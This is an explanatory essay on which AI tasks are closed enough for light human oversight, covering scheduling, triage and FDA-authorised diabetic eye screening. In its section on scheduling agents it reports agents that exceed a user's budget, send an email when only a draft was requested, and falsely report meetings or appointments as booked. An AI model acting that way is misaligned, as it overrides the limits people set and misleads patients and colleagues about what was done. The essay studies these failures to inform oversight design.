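# Which AI tasks are closed enough for light human oversight: scheduling, triage and diagnostic screening

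## What a closed task is and what light oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system, judging whether it is behaving acceptably and stepping in when it is not. This takes time, often that of scarce specialists, so hospitals, regulators and firms want to know which tasks AI can do with little oversight. A common answer is that narrow tasks with fixed rules and checkable results need the least. The usual examples are scheduling, triage (deciding how urgently each case needs attention) and the diagnostic screening software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised.

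Tasks vary in how closed they are. At one end, a program checks whether a hospital's staff roster breaks any rules on rest and working hours that were written beforehand. The answer is yes or no, and anyone who doubts it can count the hours. *Metis AI* (Xiang Li, 2026) describes a task at the other end, in which an oncologist plans treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer and two other illnesses. The patient's family disagree about whether to treat aggressively or aim for comfort. The oncologist reads the same scans and laboratory results that a program would read, but nobody has settled what a good plan should achieve, and settling it is a large part of the job.

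People sometimes call tasks like the roster check "formally closed". The phrase has no standard definition, so it needs a working one.

### A working definition

The oldest part of the definition comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. His paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent every legal move and any other move it might consider. Fourth, it can represent whatever it learns along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver represents the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes a practical amount of computing.

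Hardly any task meets this standard. Even in chess, Simon pointed out, players cannot in practice compute the best move, only approximate it, and each reply from the opponent poses a new problem. He judged chess well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. Designing a house is even less structured, because at the start nobody can state the test that the finished design must pass. The architect handles this by breaking the job up until each piece, such as the heating system, is well structured when its turn comes.

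Simon concluded that the boundary is vague and that no formal definition is possible. Problems arrive ill structured, and become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". People therefore have to make a task closed, and they can do it badly. The roster check is easy because somebody has already turned the needs of wards and staff into written rules, but running the check doesn't show that the rules are good. Simon also aimed to show that AI programs could work on ill-structured problems with the kinds of mechanism they already had, so AI may still do an open task well.

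Even careful preparation leaves gaps. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) explained why in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, using a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but Hart asked whether it also covers an electric toy car. The people who made the rule did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided whether children's pleasure should give way to quiet. Hart traced such gaps to ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim, and described rules as having an "open texture". Whoever applies the rule to the toy car has to make a choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite. Longer rules do not remove the problem, because rules of interpretation also need interpreting.

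Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, went further. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller held that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Taken strictly, that would mean written rules alone cannot close any task. Hart's milder view fits practice better. Competent people agree about nearly all the cases a roster checker sees, and Hart accepted that plain cases are plain because people agree about them. He also said that rules work best where very few circumstances would change anyone's verdict, as with killing, or where having a settled rule matters more than its content, as with which side of the road to drive on. A minimum rest period between shifts is partly of the second kind, but it stops being so when someone has to decide whether a night on call at home counts as rest.

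Hart was writing about law. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, work on a similar problem for AI agents, programs that take actions as well as produce text. They ask when an output may become an action, and they name four things that someone must settle first:

- meaning: what exactly is the request?
- evidence: which sources may the system rely on?
- method: which procedure and tools may it use?
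- authority: who may approve the result?

A task is closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are specified when the task begins. Whatever is left unspecified is a closure gap.

Armesto and Kolb's running example is a request to rebook a business trip because a vendor has moved the meeting. Besides finding a flight, which is the easy part, the system needs the new meeting time, the current travel policy, seat data less than fifteen minutes old, and permission to hold a fare. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost stays under a stated cap. Armesto and Kolb call these limits a delegation envelope. The system goes ahead if the request is inside the envelope and asks if it is at the edge. If the request falls outside, the system stops or refers the matter to someone. A good itinerary based on an out-of-date policy document is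 a separate kind of failure, which they call misclosure, because nobody can approve the answer even though it may be right.

Under their scheme, the system may take an action only if the probability that all four conditions hold is at least α(R), where R measures how serious the action is and α never falls as R rises. This test is demanding, because even if each condition were 95 per cent certain and the four were independent, all of them would hold only about 81 per cent of the time. That may be enough for reformatting a document, but it is far too low for a medical recommendation. The scheme is a proposal without data, written by two executives of a company that develops such systems. They also concede that a harmful policy can authorise a harmful action.

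From these sources, we can define a *closed task* as one for which someone has fixed the permitted inputs, the possible outputs and the standard of correctness before it starts. In an *open task*, people must decide part of what counts as a correct or permitted answer during the work. Many jobs contain some of each. A scan from an untested type of machine falls outside the permitted inputs, so the task is no longer closed for that scan, even if the software still returns an answer.

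### Three questions that the word runs together

People who call a task closed often assume three further things about it, and any of them can be false.

A task can be closed without being *rule-bound*. In a rule-bound task, such as drawing up a roster, the correct output follows from rules written down in advance. When software screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, its developers fix the type of image, the possible answers and the standard beforehand, so the task is closed, but no written rules determine the answer from the image. The developers instead score the software against a *reference standard*, the best available judgement of the truth.

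They also assume that someone can check the output. A *per-output check* shows whether a particular output is correct when the system produces it. *Statistical validation* shows how often a system is right over many cases, but not which outputs are wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a taxonomy of tasks. It places proof checking and settlement reconciliation in a mechanically verifiable tier, where a machine can test every output against a specification and outside checks during operation can fall close to zero. Classification and risk pre-screening belong to a tier that people can only audit by sample.

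Their explanation depends on where the information needed to check an output is. An invented reference can look just like a real one, so rereading the paper will not expose it, and neither will a second reader or program that sees only the same page. Somebody has to search the literature. Medical images are partly like this. A second radiologist may well spot what the first one missed, but the fact that proves a reading wrong is sometimes a biopsy result or the patient's condition a year later, neither of which is in the image.

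The remaining assumption is that an error does little harm, because something catches it in time or someone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats verifiability and reversibility as separate properties of a task, along with criticality (how bad a failure would be) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). The separation matters because a task can be easy to verify but impossible to undo, as with deleting a database, one of the paper's irreversible tasks. By contrast, the quality of a draft email is hard to score, but a poor draft does little harm until somebody sends it.

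### Reading a test's accuracy

Where statistical validation is all there is, the evidence comes as a few standard figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased people a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Neither answers the patient's question, which is how likely this particular result is to be right. That is the *predictive value*, and it depends on how common the disease is (its prevalence). For a positive result:

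predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is given to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, it flags 90 of those 100 and also 90 of the 900 healthy people. A positive result is then right half the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the disease, the test flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so a positive result is right about 8 per cent of the time.

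Negative results look much better. In the first group the test clears 820 people and is wrong about 10 of them, so a negative result is right almost 99 per cent of the time. Those 10 people make light supervision difficult, because a hospital knows to expect about that many missed cases but can't tell from the figures who they are.

Accuracy also depends on the circumstances in which it is measured. Regulators authorise a medical device for an *intended use*, meaning a particular population, kind of input, condition and setting. Two FDA routes recur in discussions of AI devices. In 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. De Novo authorisation, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page, is for a device that has no such predecessor but whose safety and effectiveness can be reasonably assured by the agency's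 controls; later devices of the same type can then be compared with it.

### When a structured, checkable task still needs close review

How serious an error would be can change the supervision a task needs, even if nothing else about the task changes. Bara (2026) describes this in *HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework, for office teams that share work with AI. The team grades each task on four points: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well AI has done on similar tasks. The grades lead to one of four tiers or to a ban. These are four of the seven rows in Bara's matrix.

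| Task and AI's record on it | Errors cheap | Errors of moderate cost | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly structured, easily verified; mature record | Tier 4: limits and periodic audit | Tier 3: sampling afterwards | Tier 2: full review before use |
| Highly structured, easily verified; established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Moderately structured and verifiable; established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1: a person does the work with AI help |
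| Poorly structured or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |

In the top row, the task is as structured and verifiable as the scheme allows, and the AI has a long good record. If mistakes are internal and easy to correct, people watch the limits and audit now and then. Even then, a person reviews every output if a mistake would have legal, financial or safety consequences. This takes a lot of effort, and Bara budgets 30 to 60 per cent of the effort in Tier 2 for validation.

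Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how much the automatic check covers. If the check tests the whole standard of correctness before anything happens, a person who repeats it adds little. Li and colleagues would nearly eliminate outside checks in that case, although they have in mind short tasks whose errors are easy to recover from. Where the check covers only part of the standard, Bara's caution makes sense. In an invented scenario from the framework, AI writes software that passes its tests and looks professional, but a reviewer discovers that it follows the wrong business rule. The tests were otherwise sound but did not cover that rule.

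HAIF has had no field trial, and Bara describes its thresholds as estimates that need calibrating. It seems right that promotion is slow and demotion immediate, whatever the exact numbers turn out to be. A task needs at least eight cycles of good performance to move from Tier 3 to Tier 4, and a single critical error sends it back down.

### Degrees of human involvement

Under the heaviest oversight, a person does the work with help from AI, or approves each output before it takes effect. Under lighter oversight, a person watches the system run and can stop it, or checks a sample of outputs afterwards. Under the lightest oversight, people review only exceptions and occasional audits.

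Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They divide it into three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is working in real time. A designer who monitors performance over many cases, and retrains the system when performance drops, works at the systemic layer. A compliance officer who can order that retraining works at the third layer.

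*Light oversight* (Tiers 3 and 4 in the table) removes most real-time oversight. People set limits, handle exceptions, audit samples and watch for changes, but they do not review every output. An *autonomous system* is one whose output people or machines act on before any qualified person has reviewed the case.

There are reasons besides cost to keep human oversight light. *Agent-Native Applications (2026)* warns that reviewers do worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, and recommends letting routine work proceed within declared limits. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) links effective assessment to judgement that is at least partly independent of the system. A person who supervises from outside can keep that independence more easily than one who helps produce each result. The tutors in that study read records of students' conversations with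 an AI afterwards and gave feedback on its answers. Singapore's government has taken a middle course for AI agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, its January 2026 framework asks organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval.

Auditing a random sample lets a team estimate the error rate over time and notice if it rises, but unlike approving each output, it leaves some outputs unreviewed. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by sampling 20 per cent, which gives any particular faulty output a four in five chance of going unreviewed. In the HAIF scenario, the two sampled items are correct and the faulty one is outside the sample. Sampling therefore suits tasks in which a single error does little harm or something else catches it. If every error is a missed cancer, someone must decide beforehand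 that the expected number of misses is acceptable.

The warning matters because of *drift*, a change in patients, equipment or practice after deployment that alters a system's performance. Monitoring only the inputs can miss it because, as Li and colleagues point out, the relation between inputs and correct answers can change while the inputs look the same. To detect that kind of change, an auditor needs new cases with independently established answers.

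When a task runs through many steps, overseers must also decide how far apart the checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p to the power L. To keep that lower bound at or above a target τ, checks can be at most ln τ ÷ ln p steps apart, rounded down. Li and colleagues give the example of p at 95 per cent and a target of 50 per cent, which allows 13 steps. A target of 90 per cent allows only 2. The formula adds little for reading one scan, which is a single step. It matters more for an agent that rebooks a trip and then notifies everyone concerned, but it can be used only if p is known, and p has to be measured afresh in each deployment.

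### The "Metis AI" argument

The oncologist's task is not closed, because the family disagree about the standard of correctness. Xiang Li, of Massachusetts General Hospital, argues that a large class of tasks is like this, and that they are hard to automate even though people do them entirely on computers.

Xiang Li distinguishes two forms of *metis*, a Greek word for practical knowledge of particular situations. One is familiarity with a particular system, which automation can gradually absorb. The other is knowledge that formalising destroys. For example, if a patient has never spoken about what "quality of life" means to them, there may be no fact to record until they work it out in conversation. On this account, more data helps when information is missing, but not when people interpret the same information differently. Xiang Li names five features that make a task resistant to automation: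 consequences that no one can undo, dependence on human relationships, vague or contested norms, adversaries who adapt, and the need for a named person to answer for the result.

Some of this is about authority and values. A simple tax return is easy to compute, but somebody must still sign it under penalty of perjury. A better survival forecast would not reconcile a family divided over aggressive treatment. These claims do not depend on how capable the AI is, and they match Hart's indeterminacy of aim and Armesto and Kolb's gap in authority. But they are less permanent than Xiang Li suggests, because legislatures and professions decide who must sign what and can change those rules. Even if societies will always want someone to answer for some decisions, which decisions those are may change.

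Other claims, about what AI can do, are much weaker. Xiang Li says flatly that AI cannot plan the treatment in the example and that it fails at the whole class, but reports no experiment. The main medical evidence is IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early system whose recommendations oncologists rejected in up to half of cases. Their reasons included patients' other illnesses, local drug supply and insurance, which are mostly facts that someone could have given the system.

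The examples in *Metis AI* also fit poorly with its conclusion. The paper first lists spam filtering as a task that AI handles natively, then uses it to illustrate adversaries who adapt. It treats high-frequency market-making as native to AI, but uses a single $500 million algorithmic trade to illustrate irreversibility. So AI can do a task that has one of the five features. Xiang Li expects tasks with three or more of them to resist AI the longest, but offers no test of that either. The paper accepts that AI can now do face recognition and simple tax preparation, and explains such changes by saying that the essential difficulty turned out to be reducible to pattern-matching. If every task that AI masters is removed from the resistant class in this way, no success by AI could count against the theory.

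The July review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that leading AI systems have exceeded documented human expert baselines on bounded, well-specified tasks that people can evaluate. This is evidence about closed tasks, and it does not show how well AI would plan a patient's treatment. But given how quickly results on closed tasks have improved, assuming that AI cannot plan treatment is a poor basis for deciding how to supervise it.

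Xiang Li's point about review is a better basis: when AI drafts a plan for a task like the oncologist's, a doctor reviewing it afterwards must either redo the whole judgement or approve the plan without checking it. Xiang Li recommends that the doctor lead and the AI assist. That advice holds even if the AI's plan is excellent, because the doctor has nothing to check it against until the patient and the family have settled what they want from treatment.

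## Scheduling: rosters, appointments and school timetables

Scheduling is the most plainly rule-bound of the usual examples of closed tasks. A hospital knows how many nurses each ward needs and how long they must rest, and a nurse whose shifts break a rule can point to it. But the rules usually allow many schedules, and people care which one they get. Choosing among those schedules can raise the same problem the oncologist had, who could not compute a treatment plan because nobody had settled what a good plan should achieve.

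### Constraints and objectives

A scheduling problem has *constraints*, which are conditions that every acceptable schedule must meet, such as having a nurse on each night shift. A schedule that meets them all is *feasible*. The problem also has an *objective*, which is a score for ranking feasible schedules, such as total overtime. A feasible schedule with the best possible score is *optimal*.

Suppose a ward has three nurses, A, B and C, and needs one on the day shift and one on the night shift for three days. Nobody may work twice in a day or take a day shift right after a night shift. Here are three rosters, with the day nurse before the slash and the night nurse after it.

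| Roster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Nights worked | Total shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A/B | C/B | A/B | B works all three | A 2, B 3, C 1 |
| Second | A/B | A/C | B/A | one each | A 3, B 2, C 1 |
| Third | C/B | A/C | B/A | one each | two each |

Checking a roster takes five comparisons, three to check that the day and night nurses differ and two to check that no night nurse works the next morning. All three rosters pass, so the rules give no reason to prefer one over another. The first gives B every night. The second shares the nights equally but gives A three shifts and C only one. Most ward managers would probably pick the third, but if B looks after a child during the day and has asked for nights, the first may suit everybody.

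There are six ways to fill the first day and four ways to fill each later day, so 96 rosters are legal. A single nurse works every night in 24 of them, and every nurse gets one day shift and one night shift in only 6. A program that picked a legal roster at random would therefore give one nurse all the nights a quarter of the time.

Over 28 days, the check takes only 55 comparisons, while there are more than 100 quadrillion legal rosters. A problem with that many possibilities can still be easy if a clever method can skip most of them. But many realistic scheduling problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that finds the best answer quickly in every large case. *Asymptotically optimal appointment schedules with customer no-shows* (2017) analyses one of them, in which a clinic sets appointment times to minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime.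 In practice, people solve it with heuristics, methods that find good schedules without proving they are the best.

A program can therefore check each schedule for feasibility and compare the scores of any two, but it usually can't confirm quickly that no better schedule exists. No program can confirm that the score measures the right thing. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of a patient's time are worth one minute of a doctor's, and the weights in the clinic's sum express that decision.

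### A hospital's unwritten rules

Real rosters have many more rules, some of them unwritten. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes automating the rosters that head nurses had drawn up by hand for about 760 nurses in 19 wards. The researchers began with a standard set of rules for Japanese hospitals, then concentrated on obstetrics and gynaecology, which has especially strict requirements. Every four weeks for about a year, they generated a roster, the head nurse pointed out anything unacceptable or unnatural, and they revised the rules.

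They ended with ten kinds of hard constraint, which a roster must satisfy, and nine kinds of soft constraint, which it should satisfy as far as possible. One hard constraint keeps certain pairs of nurses off the same shift. The soft constraints include pairing novices with their mentors and avoiding a single working day between rest days. Each breach of a soft constraint adds a penalty. For constraints that set a limit, the penalty is the square of the deviation, so being two nurses short on one night adds 4, while being one short on each of two nights adds 2 in total. Each ward ranks its soft constraints, and the program minimises the penalties in that order.

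After a year, Nabeshima and colleagues still called their set of rules "inherently incomplete". Head nurses know things about their staff that they notice only when a roster conflicts with that knowledge, so the team added tools for changing rosters by hand. Six wards were trying out the system when the paper appeared.

Language models can now do some of this translation from wishes into mathematics, which makes the choice of weights easier to miss. *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for such translation, includes nurse rosters in which a published weight of 1 becomes "slightly prefers" and a weight of 2 becomes "prefers". The models are given only the words and have to assign the numbers. With weights of 1 and 2, denying a day off to two nurses who slightly prefer it counts as much as denying it to one who prefers it. With weights of 1 and 3, it counts less. Both pairs of weights rank the wishes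 as the words do, but they can lead to different rosters. A head nurse who sees only the finished roster will not know that the model set the weights.

### Boston's school start times

In the winter of 2016, Boston's school district held a competition for a better way to plan its buses and realign its start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, its algorithm assigned students to stops, combined the stops into routes and assigned vehicles to the routes. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that many districts stagger their start times so that a bus can serve an early school and then a later one, but that choosing the times also means balancing other, competing objectives.

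Boston officials wanted teenagers to sleep longer. They said they had to start elementary schools earlier to do this without raising transport costs (GBH, 2017). The School Committee unanimously approved the plan in December 2017. The plan changed start times at 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). Most high schools would start after 8 a.m., but some schools for younger children would start as early as 7:15.

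Parents protested against the plan. CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests* reported that some elementary schools would have started about two hours earlier. An earlier finish also meant paying for more after-school care. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups said the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour, according to Metro. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan, writing that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

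The complaints were about the plan's effects on families, not errors in the computation. The district kept using the routing algorithm, which had a narrower aim and had helped cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. One complaint, though, concerned the district's broken promise to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students. An earlier WBUR report (2017) described parents at one such school, the Henderson, asking why it would open so much earlier. If someone had entered the promise as a constraint, a program could have detected the breach before any parent did.

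Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) say in *Let's Have a Conversation* that the Boston plan failed because the people affected felt excluded from the process. Martin helped design the Boston algorithm, so this is partly a designer's account of a setback, and the parents also had substantive objections. But he and his colleagues changed their method for San Francisco. Instead of recommending one schedule, they gave officials tools for comparing thousands of reasonable ones, which their algorithms had found among more than a septillion possibilities, according to the Darden School of Business.

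INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that San Francisco used the tools to change start times across all 133 of its schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year on transport. In a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved. These results may not be due entirely to the tools, because a new California law on start times was about to apply to the district anyway.

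Drossman and colleagues then tested whether a language model could help someone choose a schedule through conversation. They reduced the San Francisco problem to ten schools and three possible start times, which still leaves 59,049 possible schedules. Other language models played parents, principals and officials, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the system found the simulated person's best schedule 65 per cent of the time. When it had to answer after a single exchange, it did so only 17 per cent of the time, even though the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start.

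This supports the idea that people need to see proposals before they can specify an objective. But each simulated person had a definite formula for the system to discover, and each conversation served only one person. In Boston, parents of young children and parents of teenagers wanted different things, and even skilful questioning would not have turned their wishes into a single objective.

### Appointment overbooking and who waits

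Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two patients into one slot, expecting that one won't come. *Predictive overbooking* uses machine learning to estimate each patient's chance of attending, then schedules patients to minimise a weighted sum of waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this method in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic. About 30 per cent of the clinic's patients were Black, according to Healthcare Brew (2023). Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. The researchers found that the best existing scheduling methods made the Black patients in the data wait about 30 per cent longer than the others.

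*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with some of the same authors, explains how this happens using an example of five patients in four half-hour slots. Patient *a* has the first slot, *d* and *e* share the second, *c* has the third and *b* has the last. The system puts the patients least likely to attend, *c*, *d* and *e*, in the double booking and the slot just after it because that arrangement is the most efficient. If *d* and *e* both arrive, one of them waits half an hour and *c* starts late. Patient *b* waits only if all three come, and *a* never waits.

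If *c*, *d* and *e* each attend half the time, any of them who comes has a one in four chance of waiting, compared with one in eight for *b*. In the example, *c*, *d* and *e* are Black, and *a* and *b* are not. Shanklin and colleagues trace the difference in attendance largely to low income, and they accept that the predictions are accurate.

They compare four remedies. Schedule quality here combines waiting, idle time and overtime, and the losses are relative to the standard method.

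| Change to the system | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | none |
| Assume the same chance of attending for everyone | none | 14% |
| Predict attendance without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

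Removing data such as postcode and employment leaves a gap of 10 per cent because past missed appointments, which the system still uses, also correlate with race. The last remedy, which Samorani and colleagues had proposed, keeps the accurate predictions and changes only the objective. It reduces efficiency only slightly, but the program has to use patients' race. Some clinics may be reluctant to do that, and whether it is lawful depends on the sector and country. These figures come from one clinic's data, so another clinic would have to measure its own trade-off.

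Finding this problem required comparing average waits between groups over many sessions. Checking one appointment or one day's schedule would not have revealed it, because every booking was permitted and the forecasts were sound. The same comparison is worth making for other groups, since *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times* reports that household income, the share of single caregivers and English proficiency are also significant indicators of missed appointments.

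### Agents that book, cancel and send messages

A bad roster proposed by a scheduling program does no harm until someone publishes it. But an AI agent can read the calendar, make the booking and notify everyone itself, so its mistakes take effect at once. A clinic can restore a cancelled appointment only if no other patient has taken the slot.

Restricting what an agent may do can limit the damage. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, an agent may rebook on its own only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra fare is no more than $200. It refers higher fares, international trips and visa risks to a person, and it asks for the new meeting time if that is missing. Even within these limits, the agent only holds a fare and drafts a notification. If a referral fails, it releases the hold.

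Writing the limits down makes gaps visible. For example, a domestic flight at the same price in a lower cabin is not listed among the cases the agent may handle alone or those it must refer, although a separate line requires approval for any change of cabin. Limits on single actions can also miss the total: three changes to one trip at $150 each would each fall within the cap but cost $450 together. Armesto and Kolb therefore also require a test of the whole sequence of actions, which covers cumulative risk and requires different parties to carry out certain pairs of steps.

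An agent may still overstep limits given only as instructions. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' failures, describes an agent that books a hotel room at 1,200 yuan when the user set a budget below 800, and one that sends a rejection email when the user asked only for a draft. In another example, the agent fails to create a calendar entry but tells everyone that the meeting is arranged. These examples define types of failure but do not show how common they are.

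Enforcing limits outside the agent is safer. *AC4A* (2026) demonstrates this with a calendar. When an agent requests a user's availability for June, the system blocks the request until the user grants permission to read June. A request for July still fails after that. A fare cap could work the same way, because software can compare the fare with the cap before any payment. A limit on visa risk is harder to enforce, because somebody has to judge the risk.

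Agents have become very good at ordinary office scheduling. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated office with a calendar, email and customer records. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7 per cent of them. In 2024 the best agent completed 43 per cent, although part of the rise comes from corrections to the test. Leading models no longer choose unavailable slots or change the wrong calendar event, both major sources of error in 2024.

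Claude Fable 5 still took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9 per cent of tasks. That is about 13 of the roughly 16 tasks it failed, so most of its failures did harm, although Styles and Miller conclude that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. In one test, a user asked an agent to book a meeting with a colleague if he had any overdue tasks. He had two tasks due that day but none overdue, and the agent booked the meeting anyway. A check for calendar clashes would not have caught this mistake. Real offices are also messier than the simulation, and the tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

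A calendar check also misses privacy breaches. In a scenario from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a colleague asks when a user is busy, and the user's calendar includes a cancer follow-up, a harassment complaint and an interview with a competitor. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the busy times without the event titles. An agent that included the titles would have answered the question just as accurately.

Results from healthcare are less complete. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) reports that CareConnect, an agent for booking appointments, succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 85 per cent for human receptionists. The agent did worse when a patient's requirements conflicted. The paper also reports that CareConnect takes 6.6 seconds per task and a receptionist takes 180, but the 6.6 seconds is the time for three computer requests and does not measure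 how long a patient spends on a booking.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes Polaris, an agent that talks to patients, and measures how often it says it has booked an appointment when it hasn't. The developers audited thousands of conversations about scheduling and found this error in 0.49 per cent of them. They then added a program that checks during the conversation whether the appointment exists in the clinic's system, and the rate fell to 0.13 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 such conversations would still produce 130 false bookings. A patient may discover the error only on arriving at the clinic, so it would be sensible to also send a separate confirmation from the clinic's own records.

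### Which parts of scheduling are closed

Checking whether a schedule is feasible is a closed task once the rules and data are fixed, because a program can test every roster or booking before it takes effect. The data need more attention than the test, since a roster can satisfy every rule and still include a nurse who resigned last week.

The objective is open until someone chooses it, but a person doesn't have to review every schedule after that. A clinic can decide once how to weigh waiting against overtime, let the program run, and compare waits between groups every few months. In Simon's terms, the clinic has then prepared the problem for the solver. Boston's plan needed much more oversight because a single decision would change the morning routines of families across the city, and an audit afterwards would have come too late for them.

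Exceptions make a closed task open again. At the Yamanashi hospital, illness and training sometimes leave a ward with too few nurses to satisfy the hard constraints. The program has a setting that lets it break these constraints, with penalties as before. The check can then count the breaches, but it cannot determine whether five tired nurses are safer than four rested ones. The head nurse should decide when to use this setting and review each resulting roster.

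Authority to act is also open until an organisation grants it. US law does not treat software that only manages appointment schedules as a medical device, so clinics have to set many of the limits themselves. Questions of authority also make it harder to hand over work beyond scheduling. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two AI models to rate 18,796 work tasks, and estimated that agents could take over 2.5 per cent of the world's task time completely and do at least part of the work in 35.2 per cent. The barriers it recorded include rules that a person must perform or sign for the work, and systems that agents could not normally access.

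In a clinic, the most serious exception is a caller who asks for an appointment but needs something else. Patients who ring Polaris to book may mention symptoms, medicines or abnormal test results, and the agent must choose between a routine appointment, an urgent one and advice to seek emergency care. The program that checks bookings can confirm that a routine appointment exists for next Thursday, but it can't confirm that the patient can safely wait until then.

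## Screening for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images

Clinics use software to screen for diabetic eye disease and decide whether patients can wait up to a year, and no doctor has to look at the images first.

Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but the FDA (2018) estimated that about half of patients with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the images. The system is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker, formerly IDx, is now Digital Diagnostics (Babić, Tomić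 and colleagues, 2026, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*).

### From four photographs to a referral

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure that led to authorisation. In an ordinary primary care clinic, an operator with four hours of training and no previous experience of photographing eyes takes two pictures of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.

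The operator sends the four pictures to a server, where a first program checks their quality. It has separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the right area of the retina is in view. If the pictures fail, the operator learns whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality and tries again. After three failed attempts, staff widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more attempts.

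Once the pictures pass, a second program takes seconds to check them for signs of disease. It has detectors for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits). Most of the detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another machine-learning algorithm combines the detectors' findings, and a preset threshold determines the result.

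The clinic receives one of three outputs. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the wording of the first two.

| Output | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye care professional |
| Negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Test again in 12 months |
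| Insufficient image quality | Retest immediately or refer |

A primary care doctor passes on the result and arranges any referral, but usually cannot tell from the photographs whether the result is right. IDx-DR is therefore an autonomous system, even though a doctor is involved.

### How the intended use closes the task

IDx-DR may be used only for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. According to the FDA, clinics should not use it for anyone who has persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. Clinics also should not use it during pregnancy, because retinopathy can then progress very rapidly.

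These exclusions remove patients for whom the fixed outputs would be wrong even if the software read the photographs perfectly. For example, a pregnant woman with healthy retinas should not wait 12 months for her next test, and a man whose vision has suddenly blurred needs an eye examination whatever the software finds.

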